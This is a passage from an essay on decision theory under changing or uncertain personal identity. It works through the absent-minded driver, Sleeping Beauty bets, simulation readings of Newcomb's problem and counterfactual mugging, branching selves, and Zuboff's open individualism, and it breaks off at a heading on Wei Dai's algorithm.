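In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change should make decisions using a weighted average of her present self's values and those of her other selves. In one of his examples, Fernando can make a binding choice now to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He wants to do this, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose the scheme is worth +10 by his present values and −12 by his later ones. If he gives his present values a weight of 0.6 and his later values 0.4, the average is 6 − 4.8, or +1.2, so he signs up.

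Pettigrew's theory gives the woman's earlier self a say in her decision, but this doesn't support paying, because her values are the same before and after the toss. At both times she thinks having $10 less is worse, and she would like $1,000,000. Whatever weights she uses, averaging identical valuations gives the same valuation, so paying after heads still comes out at −$10. As in counterfactual mugging, a person's values stay the same in everyday choices such as whether to take an umbrella, and Pettigrew says his theory has nothing new to add about those choices.

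The selves differ in what they know, so one might try averaging their probabilities as well. If the woman gives her earlier self's beliefs a weight of *w*, then after seeing heads she treats tails as having probability *w*/2. If she judges her policy by these odds, she pays the predictor as long as *w* is more than about one in 50,000. But she will also make bad bets. With *w* at 0.1, she treats tails as 5% likely, so even while looking at a coin that shows heads, she would pay $4 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed tails. An updateless agent pays the predictor but doesn't buy the ticket, because a policy of buying it after heads always loses $4 when followed.

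## One chooser on several occasions, in copies and in simulations

A person can also disagree with her earlier self even when both know and want the same things. Piccione and Rubinstein showed this with their absent-minded driver. He is in a bar, planning his journey home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

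Suppose he can plan only to turn off or to carry on. If he plans to turn off, he turns off at the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to carry on, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. Neither plan gets him home, because he would have to act differently at two exits he can't tell apart. He therefore decides to carry on.

When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, or 2 on average, while his plan of carrying on is worth 1. He now wants to turn off, although he has learned nothing new, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit without knowing which it was. If he then reasons that he would also have turned off at any earlier exit, he must conclude that this is the first one and that he should carry on after all, and the same reasoning starts over.

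The absent-minded driver problem breaks only one of the four assumptions behind a single linear lifetime, that of full memory, so closed individualists face it as much as anyone else.

### What the driver can change

He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he carries on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

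His expected payoff is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising in this way can beat every fixed plan only if a person may face the same choice twice without being able to tell.

By one method of calculation, he is still dissatisfied with this plan on the road. Someone following it always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at any exit he should give the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. Suppose that he reconsiders *p* for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff is now

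0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*)

which is greatest at *p* = 1/3. He would like to carry on half as often as he planned.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is a paradox. One defence of their conclusion is that at an exit he decides only whether to turn off there. He has no control over the other exit, so he should assume that he follows his plan at it. Turning off is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. If he carries on from the first exit, he can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4, or 2, and if he carries on from the second he gets 1. Carrying on is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise find that the best plan is dynamically consistent if they treat the driver as a team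 of separate selves.

*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* attributes the paradox to the way Piccione and Rubinstein describe the problem. It argues that under a proper description, one person never faces the same information twice on a single path, and the paradox disappears. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that they had aimed to point out major faults in the usual model of forgetful decision makers. However one describes the case, a driver deciding whether to exit needs some probability for being at the first exit, and 0.6 isn't the only candidate.

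### Halfers and thirders

Philosophers argue about such probabilities using the Sleeping Beauty problem. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes it as follows. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

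Halfers say 1/2, because she was certain to wake up whichever way it landed. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. These are self-locating beliefs, since they depend on which moment she thinks it is now. Thirders follow a general rule, often called the self-indication assumption, that the probability of being in a situation should be proportional to the number of times one can expect to be in it. The driver's 0.6 comes from this rule. A halfer first gives each complete course of events its ordinary probability, then divides that equally among the occasions within it. If the driver carries on two times in three, he turns off at the first exit on 1/3 of his journeys and reaches both exits on the other 2/3. A halfer would therefore give the first exit a probability of 1/3 plus half of 2/3, which is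 2/3.

In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams and, while dreaming, gives heads a probability of 1/2. He argues that principles accepted by halfers who follow David Lewis require her to lower that probability when she learns that the experimenters have woken her today. With two further assumptions about the dreams, he arrives at the thirders' answer of 1/3.

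One way to test the two positions is to see which bets they lead Beauty to accept. Christopher Hitchcock designed bets that cost a halfer money however the coin lands. Beauty can bet on tails on Sunday and on heads each time she wakes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | Not offered | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT considers all these bets fair. But as Conitzer recounts, Draper and Pust pointed out that a halfer who follows EDT will refuse to bet when she wakes. She assumes that if she accepts now, she also accepts on any other awakening, so she stands to win 10 on heads and lose 20 on tails.

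Briggs (2010) proved more generally that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both safe from such sets of bets. Thirders multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of awakenings it contains. Followers of EDT multiply the stakes by the same number, because they expect to make the same choice every time. Beauty needs to do exactly one of these, because doing neither gives too little weight to what she stands to lose on tails, and doing both gives it too much.

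The same pattern appears in the absent-minded driver problem. The table shows the probability of continuing that each kind of driver settles on and its ex ante value.

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT | 0.74, worth 1.316 | 0.67, worth 1.333 |
| Follows EDT | 0.67, worth 1.333 | 0.53, worth 1.275 |

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer shows what can go wrong if she doesn't. In his version, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second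 coin landed "opposite".

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders should agree that the second coin landed "opposite" with probability 2/3. A follower of CDT expects the new bet to return 22, so she won't pay 24 for it. A follower of EDT thinks that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, because the two situations are symmetrical. By her reckoning, she would gain 18 if the coin landed "opposite" and lose 24 if it landed "grey", so her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She accepts, but because she also took the first bet, she loses 2 overall whatever happens.

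Conitzer traces the mistake to the evidence the agent uses. She counts her choice in a black room as part of the same policy, but she has seen white, which rules out the one case where betting in a black room loses money (black on Monday and grey on Tuesday). Judged in advance, buying these bets whenever possible loses 3 on average, so an updateless agent refuses them. EDT with halfing therefore doesn't always reproduce updateless choice, at least if a follower of EDT recognises that she would act the same way in situations that look different.

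### Taylor's theorem

In 2016, before she suggested looking beyond closed individualism, Jessica Taylor proved a result about agents who have no memory and choose based only on their current observation. If a policy is best ex ante, an agent who follows CDT and thirding, and who expects to follow that policy, will never expect to gain by departing from it. Decision theorists call a policy that passes this test "ratifiable". Cooper and colleagues note that Piccione and Rubinstein had proved much the same result in 1997.

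The reason is simple enough to sketch. Let N(*s*) be the number of times an agent can expect to be in situation *s* if she follows her policy. Let G(*s*) be what she would gain by acting differently there just once and otherwise keeping to the policy. Now suppose that she changes the policy very slightly, so that she acts in this different way with a small extra probability ε every time she makes the observation. She will hardly ever do so twice, so the policy's ex ante value changes by about

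ε × Σ*ₛ* N(*s*) × G(*s*)

A thirder gives situation *s* the probability N(*s*) divided by the sum of all the N's. The gain she expects from acting differently now is therefore

Σ*ₛ* N(*s*) × G(*s*) ÷ Σ*ₛ* N(*s*)

Both expressions contain the same sum. If she expects to gain by departing from the policy, a slightly different policy would have been better from the start, so her policy wasn't the best one.

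If the driver uses CDT and thirding, carrying on instead of turning off raises his expected payoff by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*). When he plans at the bar, his expected payoff is 4*p* − 3*p*², which has slope 4 − 6*p*. The gain and the slope are both zero at *p* = 2/3, positive below it and negative above it, so on the road he has no reason to depart from the plan that was best at the bar.

But a bad policy can pass the test. Suppose that the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and the end of the road is worth 2. The driver should carry on at both exits. But if he expects to turn off at every exit, then when he reaches one he is sure that it is the first. Turning off is worth 1, whereas if he carries on he expects to turn off at the second exit and get 0. He therefore sees no reason to change, and he gets 1 instead of 2. A policy of carrying on one time in four also passes the test, though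 it is worth only 0.875, less than any other policy.

He can do better only by changing his choice at both exits, but under CDT he considers changing one choice while taking the other as given. Two people who would both benefit from changing a custom can be stuck in the same way, but here the same man makes both choices. A halfer who follows EDT would carry on, because she expects to make the same choice at both exits. An updateless driver would too, because he compares whole policies from the start.

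### A simulated choice in Newcomb's problem

The theorem also applies when a predictor simulates the agent, because the simulation uses her policy on another occasion, just as Beauty does when she wakes again. Cooper and colleagues cite several writers, among them the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal, who have suggested that a person facing Newcomb's problem should wonder whether she is in the predictor's simulation.

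Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. If she is simulated, leaving the extra $1,000 causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If she is real, leaving it just costs her $1,000. Her expected gain from leaving it is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, so she can leave it while following CDT.

With less reliable predictors, it can matter whether she is a halfer or a thirder. The predictor described earlier is right 75% of the time because it simulates her half the time and otherwise guesses. A halfer then gives a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, while a thirder gives it 1/3. If they follow CDT, both take only the closed box when the open box holds $1,000. If the open box holds $400,000, taking only the closed box is still the better policy, with an expected value of $750,000 against $650,000. The thirder still does so,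 because she expects to gain about $67,000 by leaving the open box. The halfer expects to lose $50,000 by leaving it, so she takes both.

### A simulated choice in counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging with a simulation run only after tails, halfers and thirders agree that a woman who sees heads is equally likely to be real or simulated. At those odds, paying still has an expected value of $499,995, so a follower of CDT pays even after updating on everything she has seen.

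The two views lead to different decisions if the predictor runs the simulation before the toss, regardless of how the coin will land. After heads, a real woman and a simulated one both see heads, and the simulated woman's answer has no effect. A thirder assigns each of the three possibilities a probability of 1/3, so she will pay any price below $1,000,000, which is also the right limit ex ante. A halfer assigns 1/4 to each of the two women after heads and 1/2 to the simulated woman after tails. If she follows CDT, she will pay up to $2,000,000, because she underestimates her chance of being the real woman who has to pay.

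A thirder can still go wrong if there are more simulations. Suppose that on tails the predictor runs two of them and pays the $1,000,000 only if both simulated women pay, and that the price after heads is $1,500,000. Paying is a bad policy, with an expected loss of $250,000. But a woman who expects herself to pay assigns probability 1/3 to being real and 2/3 to being simulated. If she is simulated, she expects the other simulation to pay too, so she thinks the million depends on her. Paying now looks worth 2/3 × $1,000,000 − 1/3 × $1,500,000, or about $167,000, because each simulated woman counts the same million dollars as the result of her own payment. CDT with thirding also permits refusing, because if she expects the other simulation to refuse, her own payment achieves nothing. It therefore permits both policies here and gives her no way to choose the better one.

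### Whose money is it?

These calculations assume that the simulated woman wants the real one to be rich, because the simulated woman will never receive the $1,000,000 herself, and the predictor may switch her off as soon as she has answered. The calculations for the driver and Beauty don't need this assumption. The man who carries on at the exit is the same man who wakes up in the motel, and Beauty herself wins or loses her bets.

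If she counts only her own gains, paying is worth −$10 if she is real and nothing if she is simulated, or −$5 on average, so she refuses. The real woman reasons the same way and therefore gets nothing after tails. The chooser's uncertainty about which woman she is gives her a reason to pay only if the beneficiary is the same in both cases.

The formal models include that assumption, but not as an explicit claim about anyone's motives. Cooper and colleagues assign a single utility to each way the whole problem can end, and every simulation acts to increase that utility. This fits a woman who wants the money to go to a hospital, because she wants that whether she is real or simulated and doesn't need to ask who she is.

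It might also suit a woman who wants a particular person to be rich. Suppose her name is Anna and she wants Anna to have more money. A faithful simulation of her will want that too, and will pay. But ordinary self-interest doesn't seem to take this form. People want money for themselves, whoever they turn out to be, and a woman who discovered that she wasn't Anna might soon stop caring how much money Anna has.

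Parfit's view of survival helps her only partly. The simulated woman has Anna's memories and intentions, so relation R links her to Anna as she was before the toss. But the real Anna who gets the money isn't a continuation of the simulated woman. Both continue the same earlier life, as Lefty and Righty do after the operation. Parfit's patient had reason to care about Lefty because Lefty would carry on from where she left off, but that doesn't show that Lefty must care about Righty. If the predictor copied the simulated woman's memories into Anna's brain before paying her, the case for handing over the $10 would be much stronger. The winner would then remember handing it over in the simulation, and someone who accepts Parfit's conclusion could pay out of self-interest. A closed individualist who thinks people are souls or organisms could still say that the money had gone to someone else.

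Before the toss, Anna would certainly have wanted any simulation of her to be generous, and one could also offer this as a reply. But a selfish simulated woman can reject it on the same grounds as the refuser in the original problem, who was asked to pay because an earlier self would have wanted it.

### When the chooser knows which one she is

This way of rescuing CDT also depends on the woman not knowing whether she is real. She could know this if she sees a clock on the wall and knows that the predictor's simulated room has none, or if she knows that she is conscious and that simulations aren't. She can then be certain that the coin landed heads, and following CDT, she keeps her $10. Yet the prediction may be just as accurate as before, and the policy of paying just as profitable ex ante. If the accuracy and the profit gave her a reason to pay, it is hard to see why she should lose that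 reason when she learns that she is real.

Cooper and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, each can tell which twin she is. They may still be certain to act alike, but a follower of CDT who gives no probability to being her sister will defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give some probability to being things that don't share her observations, as long as their behaviour depends on hers. This restores the advice to cooperate. Taken literally, though, it means that a woman looking at her red shoes should give some probability to being the twin in blue ones.

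### Predictors who run no simulations

Cooper and colleagues also ask what an agent should believe when something depends on her policy but nobody has simulated her. In their main example, identical twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and her captors wake her twice to ask whether she will testify against her sister. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea decides once. Cooperating lowers Dorothea's payoff by 2, whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation raises it by 3.

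Theodora is the twin who behaves as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. She does this on each awakening, which makes six imagined Dorotheas and one real one. Applying thirding to these seven, Dorothea gives a probability of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being one of Theodora's simulations. Three policies then pass the test under CDT: always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. Ex ante, the 88% policy is the best and the 36% policy is the worst. As with the driver, the best policy passes the test, but Dorothea needs a reason beyond the test to prefer it.

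In another version, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random one time in five, and Theodora's behaviour on each awakening follows a square-root formula that no finite number of simulations could reproduce. Cooper and colleagues offer two solutions besides ever closer approximations. One is to imagine simulations that correctly reproduce only the effects of small departures from the policy Dorothea expects to follow. The other, which they call "generalised generalised thirding", uses no simulations and weights each thing that depends on her policy by a number large enough to reflect how sharply its behaviour would change if she changed her policy. Both methods work whenever the dependence is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, and both include the best ex ante policy among those that pass.

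The two methods can give quite different probabilities. Dorothea's probability of being herself is 1/3 in one calculation with imagined simulations and 1/6 in one with weights. Both calculations support cooperating for certain, which is the best policy ex ante. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that each problem has infinitely many suitable sets of beliefs. For instance, if a set of simulations can reproduce someone's behaviour, it still can after adding one whose answer she ignores, but the addition lowers Dorothea's probability of being herself. If this probability can vary so freely without affecting which policies pass, it seems less like her answer to the question "Who am I?" than a way of making calculations about single acts agree with calculations about policies.

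Even this freedom isn't always enough, because the results require each simulation to randomise independently of the others and don't cover predictors who treat a tiny chance differently from none. In Cooper and colleagues' example of the second problem, a demon predicted yesterday whether an agent's probability of drinking a bottle of wine would be above zero, and poisoned the wine if so. She values a glass of safe wine at 1, abstaining at 0 and drinking poison at −100, so her best policy is never to drink.

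Suppose she expects to follow that policy. She then knows that the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, she can enjoy a glass without harm, because the demon has already made its prediction. If she is the demon's prediction, it doesn't matter to her whether the wine gets poisoned, since she expects the real agent to leave it alone. She therefore has something to gain by drinking and nothing to lose, provided she gives any probability to being real. She could avoid this conclusion only by being certain that she isn't the real agent, or by taking seriously a situation that never arises under her policy, in which the wine is already poisoned. Cooper and colleagues consider both unreasonable.

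## Persons who branch and a single subject in everyone

A woman who sees heads might have a reason to pay, without wondering whether she is a simulation, if the winner of the $1,000,000 really existed and she had reason to care about that person. The winner might exist, since on one interpretation of quantum physics a coin can land both ways. Open individualism might give her a reason to care, because if there is only one subject, any winner who exists is the woman herself.

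### A coin that lands both ways

On Hugh Everett's "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, compares such a measurement to the division of a person. An observer on each branch remembers life before the measurement, just as Lefty and Righty both remember life before the operation. Each branch has a weight, and these weights have to play the role that probabilities play in other theories.

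Suppose the predictor replaces its coin with a quantum device that gives heads and tails equal weight. On the heads branch, it asks a woman for $10. On the tails branch, it gives a woman with the same past $1,000,000 if it predicted that the heads woman would pay. The policy of paying takes $10 from one successor of the earlier person and brings $1,000,000 to the other. The figure of $499,995 is now an average over two people who both exist.

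Nesov excluded this possibility by treating the coin as deterministic. If an ordinary coin has landed heads, there is no tails woman.

### Whether the two successors are connected

Each successor bears relation R to the woman before the toss, but the successors don't bear it to each other, just as Lefty and Righty don't. The heads woman can't remember what the tails woman has done since the toss or form an intention that the tails woman will carry out. A chain of psychological links could connect them only by running back to before the toss and then forward along the other branch. Lewis can't count such a chain as relation R, because doing so would also make Lefty and Righty one person.

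On his account, the two women shared stages until the toss and have since been as separate as any two people. Their shared past might make the heads woman fond of the winner, as one might be of a sister, but it doesn't make the winner's money hers.

Sider defends a different account, temporal counterpart theory, on which a person is a single stage. A stage's counterparts are other stages related to it in the right way, for instance through memory. The account resembles empty individualism, except that he thinks a stage can truly say "I was once four feet tall" if one of its past counterparts was that height. Before the toss, the woman has a future counterpart on each branch. If she is a payer, she can truly say "I will lose $10" and "I will win $1,000,000", but not "I will do both".

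His account has the odd result that, after the coin lands heads, she can truly say "I was going to win $1,000,000", because one of her past counterparts had a future counterpart who won. She still can't truly say that she has won it or that she will.

Sider's argument against Lewis relies on a case in which identity seems to hold in only one direction. Walter Mitty leads a dull suburban life and daydreams about fighting crime. Every night he gets up and fights it. At night he remembers his days, but by day he remembers nothing of his nights. Sider judges that the night man *was* the day man, since he can regret the day man's misdeeds as his own, but that the day man *will not be* the night man. If the day man learned of the crime-fighting, he would think of the night man as a lucky person living out his dream in his body.

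Sider explains this by separating the relations that connect us to our pasts from those that connect us to our futures. Memory gives a later self reason to identify with an earlier one, while anticipation and intention give an earlier self reason to identify with a later one. The day man neither anticipates the nights nor forms intentions about them. Unlike numerical identity, the counterpart relation can hold in only one direction.

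Sider doubts that the case will persuade anyone who thinks persons are bodies. He also considers a version in which Mitty dies at dawn after his first night out. In that version, it seems true the evening before that Mitty will fight crime. Sider replies that the many repetitions in the original story explain the difference, so whether the day man will be tonight's crime-fighter depends partly on what happens on other nights. Closed individualists who think identity depends only on the two people concerned will not accept this.

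If Sider is right, arguing that the heads woman has a stake in the winner's money through the earlier woman looks even less promising. The heads woman remembers the earlier woman's life, which may make her responsible for what the earlier woman did. The earlier woman anticipated the winner's life. But remembering that she once looked forward to the money doesn't give the heads woman a stake in it now.

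### Uncertainty before the split

If everyone knows in advance that both results will occur, it is hard to see what the woman could be uncertain about before the toss. Sider imagines someone who has divided many times, with one successor waking in a red room and the other in a blue one each time. Sider thinks she could reasonably expect to wake up, with 50% confidence that the room will be red. Yet counterpart theory implies that she will wake in a red room and that she will wake in a blue one, so it seems she should be certain of both.

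Sider's solution is to recognise a separate attitude towards one's own future, "future-ascription", which comes in degrees. He defends it by comparing two regions where people often divide. Someone is about to become three people, two of whom will wake in a cold room and one in a hot room. In region A, she future-ascribes being cold to degree 2/3 and dresses warmly. In region B, she is certain both that she will be cold and that she will be hot, so she has no idea what to wear. Sider thinks that people in region A, if asked at the end of their lives, would be happier with how people there made decisions.

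By the same reasoning, before the toss the woman should want to be a payer. She future-ascribes each result to degree 1/2 and again arrives at $499,995. After the toss, each successor could still wonder which one she was until she opened her eyes. A selfish woman who had to answer the predictor at that point would agree to pay if the coin showed heads, provided the prize depended on her answer.

Once she has seen heads, she no longer has that reason. Sider compares ways of deciding before one divides, and the comparison gives a successor no reason to keep acting on the earlier decision. The successor who wakes in the hot room may agree that dressing warmly was sensible and still take off her coat.

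### What else the heads woman needs

Self-interest therefore gives the heads woman no reason to pay, but a very small concern for the tails woman might. Suppose she values a dollar for the tails woman at a fraction *w* of a dollar for herself. Since the branches have equal weight, paying is the better policy whenever *w* × $1,000,000 is more than $10, or *w* is above 1/100,000. Most people care at least that much about strangers. But this reason to pay doesn't depend on the two women's shared past, because she would do the same for anyone on those terms.

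She must also accept that her payment counts in favour of the tails woman's gain, even though it doesn't cause it, because nothing she does after the toss affects the other branch. A follower of CDT will therefore refuse to pay, however much she loves the tails woman. A follower of EDT can treat her payment as evidence that the predictor has rewarded the tails woman. With an ordinary coin this evidence was useless, since after heads there was nobody to reward. The table assumes that the predictor runs no simulations.

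| | Ordinary coin | Quantum coin, counts only her own branch | Quantum coin, counts both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Follows EDT | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Before the toss, the EDT follower who counts both branches also wants to pay, so for her the conflict disappears. However, she has to find out what kind of coin the predictor used. If she cares equally about all her successors and tails occurs on a fraction *t* of the branches by weight, she pays only when *t* is above about 1/100,000. It seems strange that her decision depends on whether the predictor measured an atom or tossed a penny, when the prediction and the original odds are the same. Someone who cares about real people but not merely possible ones can accept this, because only the quantum device produces a real winner.

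### Zuboff's probability argument

Open individualism would remove the need for special concern, because the tails woman and the heads woman would be the same subject. Kolak argues for this view in *I Am You* by questioning the borders between people. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) calls his version "universalism" and supports it with an argument from probability.

He starts with conception. About 200,000,000 sperm compete to fertilise an egg, and on the ordinary view you would not exist if a different one had got there first. Your parents had to win the same race. The chance of all three conceptions going the right way is

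(1 / 200,000,000)³ = 1 in 8,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000

or 1 in 8 septillion, and your grandparents and their ancestors make it far smaller. If universalism is true, no luck was needed, because you would have been whoever was born. Zuboff treats your existence as evidence and concludes that it overwhelmingly favours universalism. On his figures for three conceptions alone, someone who began by thinking universalism a billion times less likely than the ordinary view should end up thinking it 8 million billion times more likely.

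Zuboff illustrates the inference with a huge hotel full of drugged sleepers. In the "hard" game, the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake him only if the tosses match a pattern chosen beforehand. In the "easy" game, they wake everyone. Zuboff treats the odds against waking in the hard game as equal to the odds against the three conceptions. Matching those odds would take about 83 tosses, but the difference doesn't affect the reasoning. A sleeper who wakes without knowing which game the organisers played should conclude that it was almost certainly the easy one.

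A visitor who knows that she will be shown someone awake can't draw this conclusion, because she would see the same thing in either game. Zuboff thinks we are in the visitor's position with respect to other people. We meet only people who have come to exist, so their existence doesn't surprise us. Each person can apply the argument only to herself, starting from her own existence.

When Adam Elga introduced the Sleeping Beauty problem to philosophers in 2000, he credited its name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of similar examples from Zuboff's unpublished work. Halfers can still accept the hotel inference, because a sleeper in the hotel might never have woken and so learns something by waking, whereas Beauty was sure to wake however her coin landed.

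### Whether your existence was a coincidence

The most serious objection is that nobody was waiting to be conceived. A sleeper in the hotel exists before the organisers toss the coin, so there is someone who might have been unlucky. A commenter on *a brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, a LessWrong post about Zuboff's argument, makes the point with playing cards. Any order of a shuffled pack is extremely improbable, but it is a coincidence only if it matches the order of a second pack. In the hard game, the tosses have to match a pattern chosen beforehand, but when a child is conceived, there is no earlier pattern to match.

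Zuboff agrees that a coincidence requires two independent ways of picking something out. He thinks your own perspective supplies one of them, since you would have been you whether you won or lost. But if a different sperm had won, there would have been no one for whom this was a loss. Zuboff can reply that the ordinary view specifies in advance which sperm and egg you needed. But it does the same for every other child your parents might have had, and only your existence seems to single you out from them. Anyone who denies that there are merely possible people will find no coincidence to explain.

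The argument also supports any other theory that makes your existence likely. If there were a fixed stock of souls, each certain to receive a body eventually, your existence would have been guaranteed, but there would still be many subjects.

Stalnaker had earlier objected to a related argument of Zuboff's, which inferred the existence of many universes from the fact that our universe's laws permit life. He pointed out that someone who survives a long game of Russian roulette can't infer that other people were playing too, because their games would not have improved his own chances. Zuboff later accepted this and concluded that other universes would help explain your existence only if you could have been whoever appeared in any of them, which he counted as further support for universalism. But this argument rests on the same assumption that your existence is a coincidence that needs explaining.

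One of Zuboff's arguments does not rely on probability. If one atom of your body or one of your memories had been different, you would still have existed completely. He thinks the same is true of every further small change, until the body and mind are those of somebody else. Parfit's Combined Spectrum has much the same structure, but Parfit concluded that in the middle cases it is an empty question whether the resulting person is you. Zuboff's argument will persuade only those who are sure that an experience must be either wholly theirs or not theirs at all.

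### Cooperation with a stranger

Suppose the argument succeeds and a woman regards everyone's welfare as her own. She plays a prisoner's dilemma once with a stranger, with the payoffs Taylor used for twins. Whatever the stranger does, cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the stranger's by 10. She cooperates because the total rises by 9. She can follow CDT, and her reasoning doesn't depend on a predictor or on any resemblance between the players.

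Other prisoner's dilemmas give a different result. Suppose each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 25 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player still does better by defecting, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But the total is 20 if both cooperate and 25 if only one does. An open individualist who expects the stranger to cooperate will therefore defect, and will think of the stranger's loss as her own, outweighed by her larger gain.

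Open individualism extends the chooser's self-interest from one person to everyone, but it doesn't affect how she predicts the results of her acts. So a closed individualist who cared equally about everybody would make the same choices as she does. Zuboff describes the difference by saying that if universalism is true, altruism is impossible, because concern for others is a wider form of self-interest.

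Universalism, the view that everyone is the same subject, affects how a person reasons about which person she is. Zuboff says that a universalist who wakes in the hotel learns nothing about which game the organisers played, because she would be awake in either, but he advises her to act as though it was the easy one. Suppose the easy game wakes all 1,000 sleepers, the hard game wakes exactly one, and both games are equally likely. Everyone who wakes bets $1 at even odds on which game it was. If they all bet on the easy game, the single subject wins $1,000 when they are right and loses $1 when they are wrong. She still considers the games equally likely, but she counts the winnings and losses of everyone who wakes, much as a halfer who follows evidential decision theory counts those from every awakening in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

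### Whether one subject pays the predictor

Open individualism holds that a single subject is everyone who exists, at all times. In counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin, an open individualist who has seen heads therefore counts benefits to everyone who exists, but not to people in the tails outcome, which never happened. If the predictor would benefit from her $10 as much as she would, paying makes no difference to the total. If the predictor is an unconscious machine, paying loses $10, and nobody in the actual world receives the tails prize to offset the loss.

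Her verdict before the toss depends on the predictor too, because someone has to provide the $1,000,000.

| The predictor | Value of paying, before the toss | Value of paying, after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Values each dollar as much as she does | $0 | $0 |
| Gains and loses nothing | $499,995 | −$10 |

In the top row, the prize and the payment both just move money from one part of her to another. The conflict disappears only because neither matters to her. In the bottom row, the prize costs nobody anything, and she faces the same reversal as a closed individualist. If the predictor needed the money more than she did, paying would raise the total, but she would then have the same reason to give $10 to anyone in need, with or without a coin toss.

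A quantum device changes the result in the bottom row because the tails woman now exists, and the heads woman counts the tails woman's winnings as her own. The heads woman pays if she follows EDT but still refuses if she follows CDT, because her act doesn't cause the prize. A sufficiently large universe could have the same effect with an ordinary coin. Zuboff first came to his view by imagining an infinite universe in which countless duplicates of himself and a friend sat in identical cafeterias. In such a universe, someone just like the woman has met a predictor just like hers and seen tails, so her decision would depend on the size of the universe. A closed individualist who cared about distant strangers could pay for the same reason.

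### Believers who disagree

Michael Johnson, who has written on theories of personal identity, rejects the prediction that people who believe in open individualism will always cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. He points out that they may disagree about whether consciousness depends on computation or on physical processes in the brain. Suppose two believers share a fund, and one wants to spend it on running simulated people while the other thinks that simulated people feel nothing. Both want what is best for the single subject, but they will compete for the money. Johnson also notes that it is unclear what believing the theory amounts to, so someone might profess it without acting on it.

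His caveat fits the prisoner's dilemma calculations, which assumed that both players would add up the same total. Johnson makes the more modest claim that open individualism suggests certain Schelling points, outcomes that people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose them.

One might also give the theory some probability without believing it. *An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity* is a self-described speculative essay from 2026 that LessWrong's automated screening rejected. It argues that nobody can rule out open individualism from her own experience, and concludes that even a selfish person should give some weight to other people's pain and pleasure in case they turn out to be hers. It calls this rule "Eternalized Expected Utility".

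On a simple version of the rule, a woman who gives open individualism a probability *c* counts a stranger's gains at *c* times their value. With Taylor's payoffs, she cooperates if 10*c* is more than 1, which means *c* is above 10%. The essay denies that the rule requires complete altruism, because people have to look after themselves to get anything done. But with 8 billion other people, even a probability of 1% gives them together 80 million times the weight she gives herself, so the rule lets her favor her own interests much less than the essay suggests.

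A small probability would also be enough to make her pay after a quantum toss, if she followed EDT and the prize cost nobody anything. With an ordinary coin in a world without duplicates, even certainty wouldn't be enough. She may be unsure which existing people are her, but the person who would have won doesn't exist.

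## The chooser as a policy or a computation

An updateless agent pays the predictor even when the coin is an ordinary one and no winning version of the agent exists. Some decision theorists explain this by saying that the chooser is a rule or a computation, not a person at a moment. Its output appears wherever someone runs or predicts it, possibly in several places at once.

### Wei Dai's algorithm

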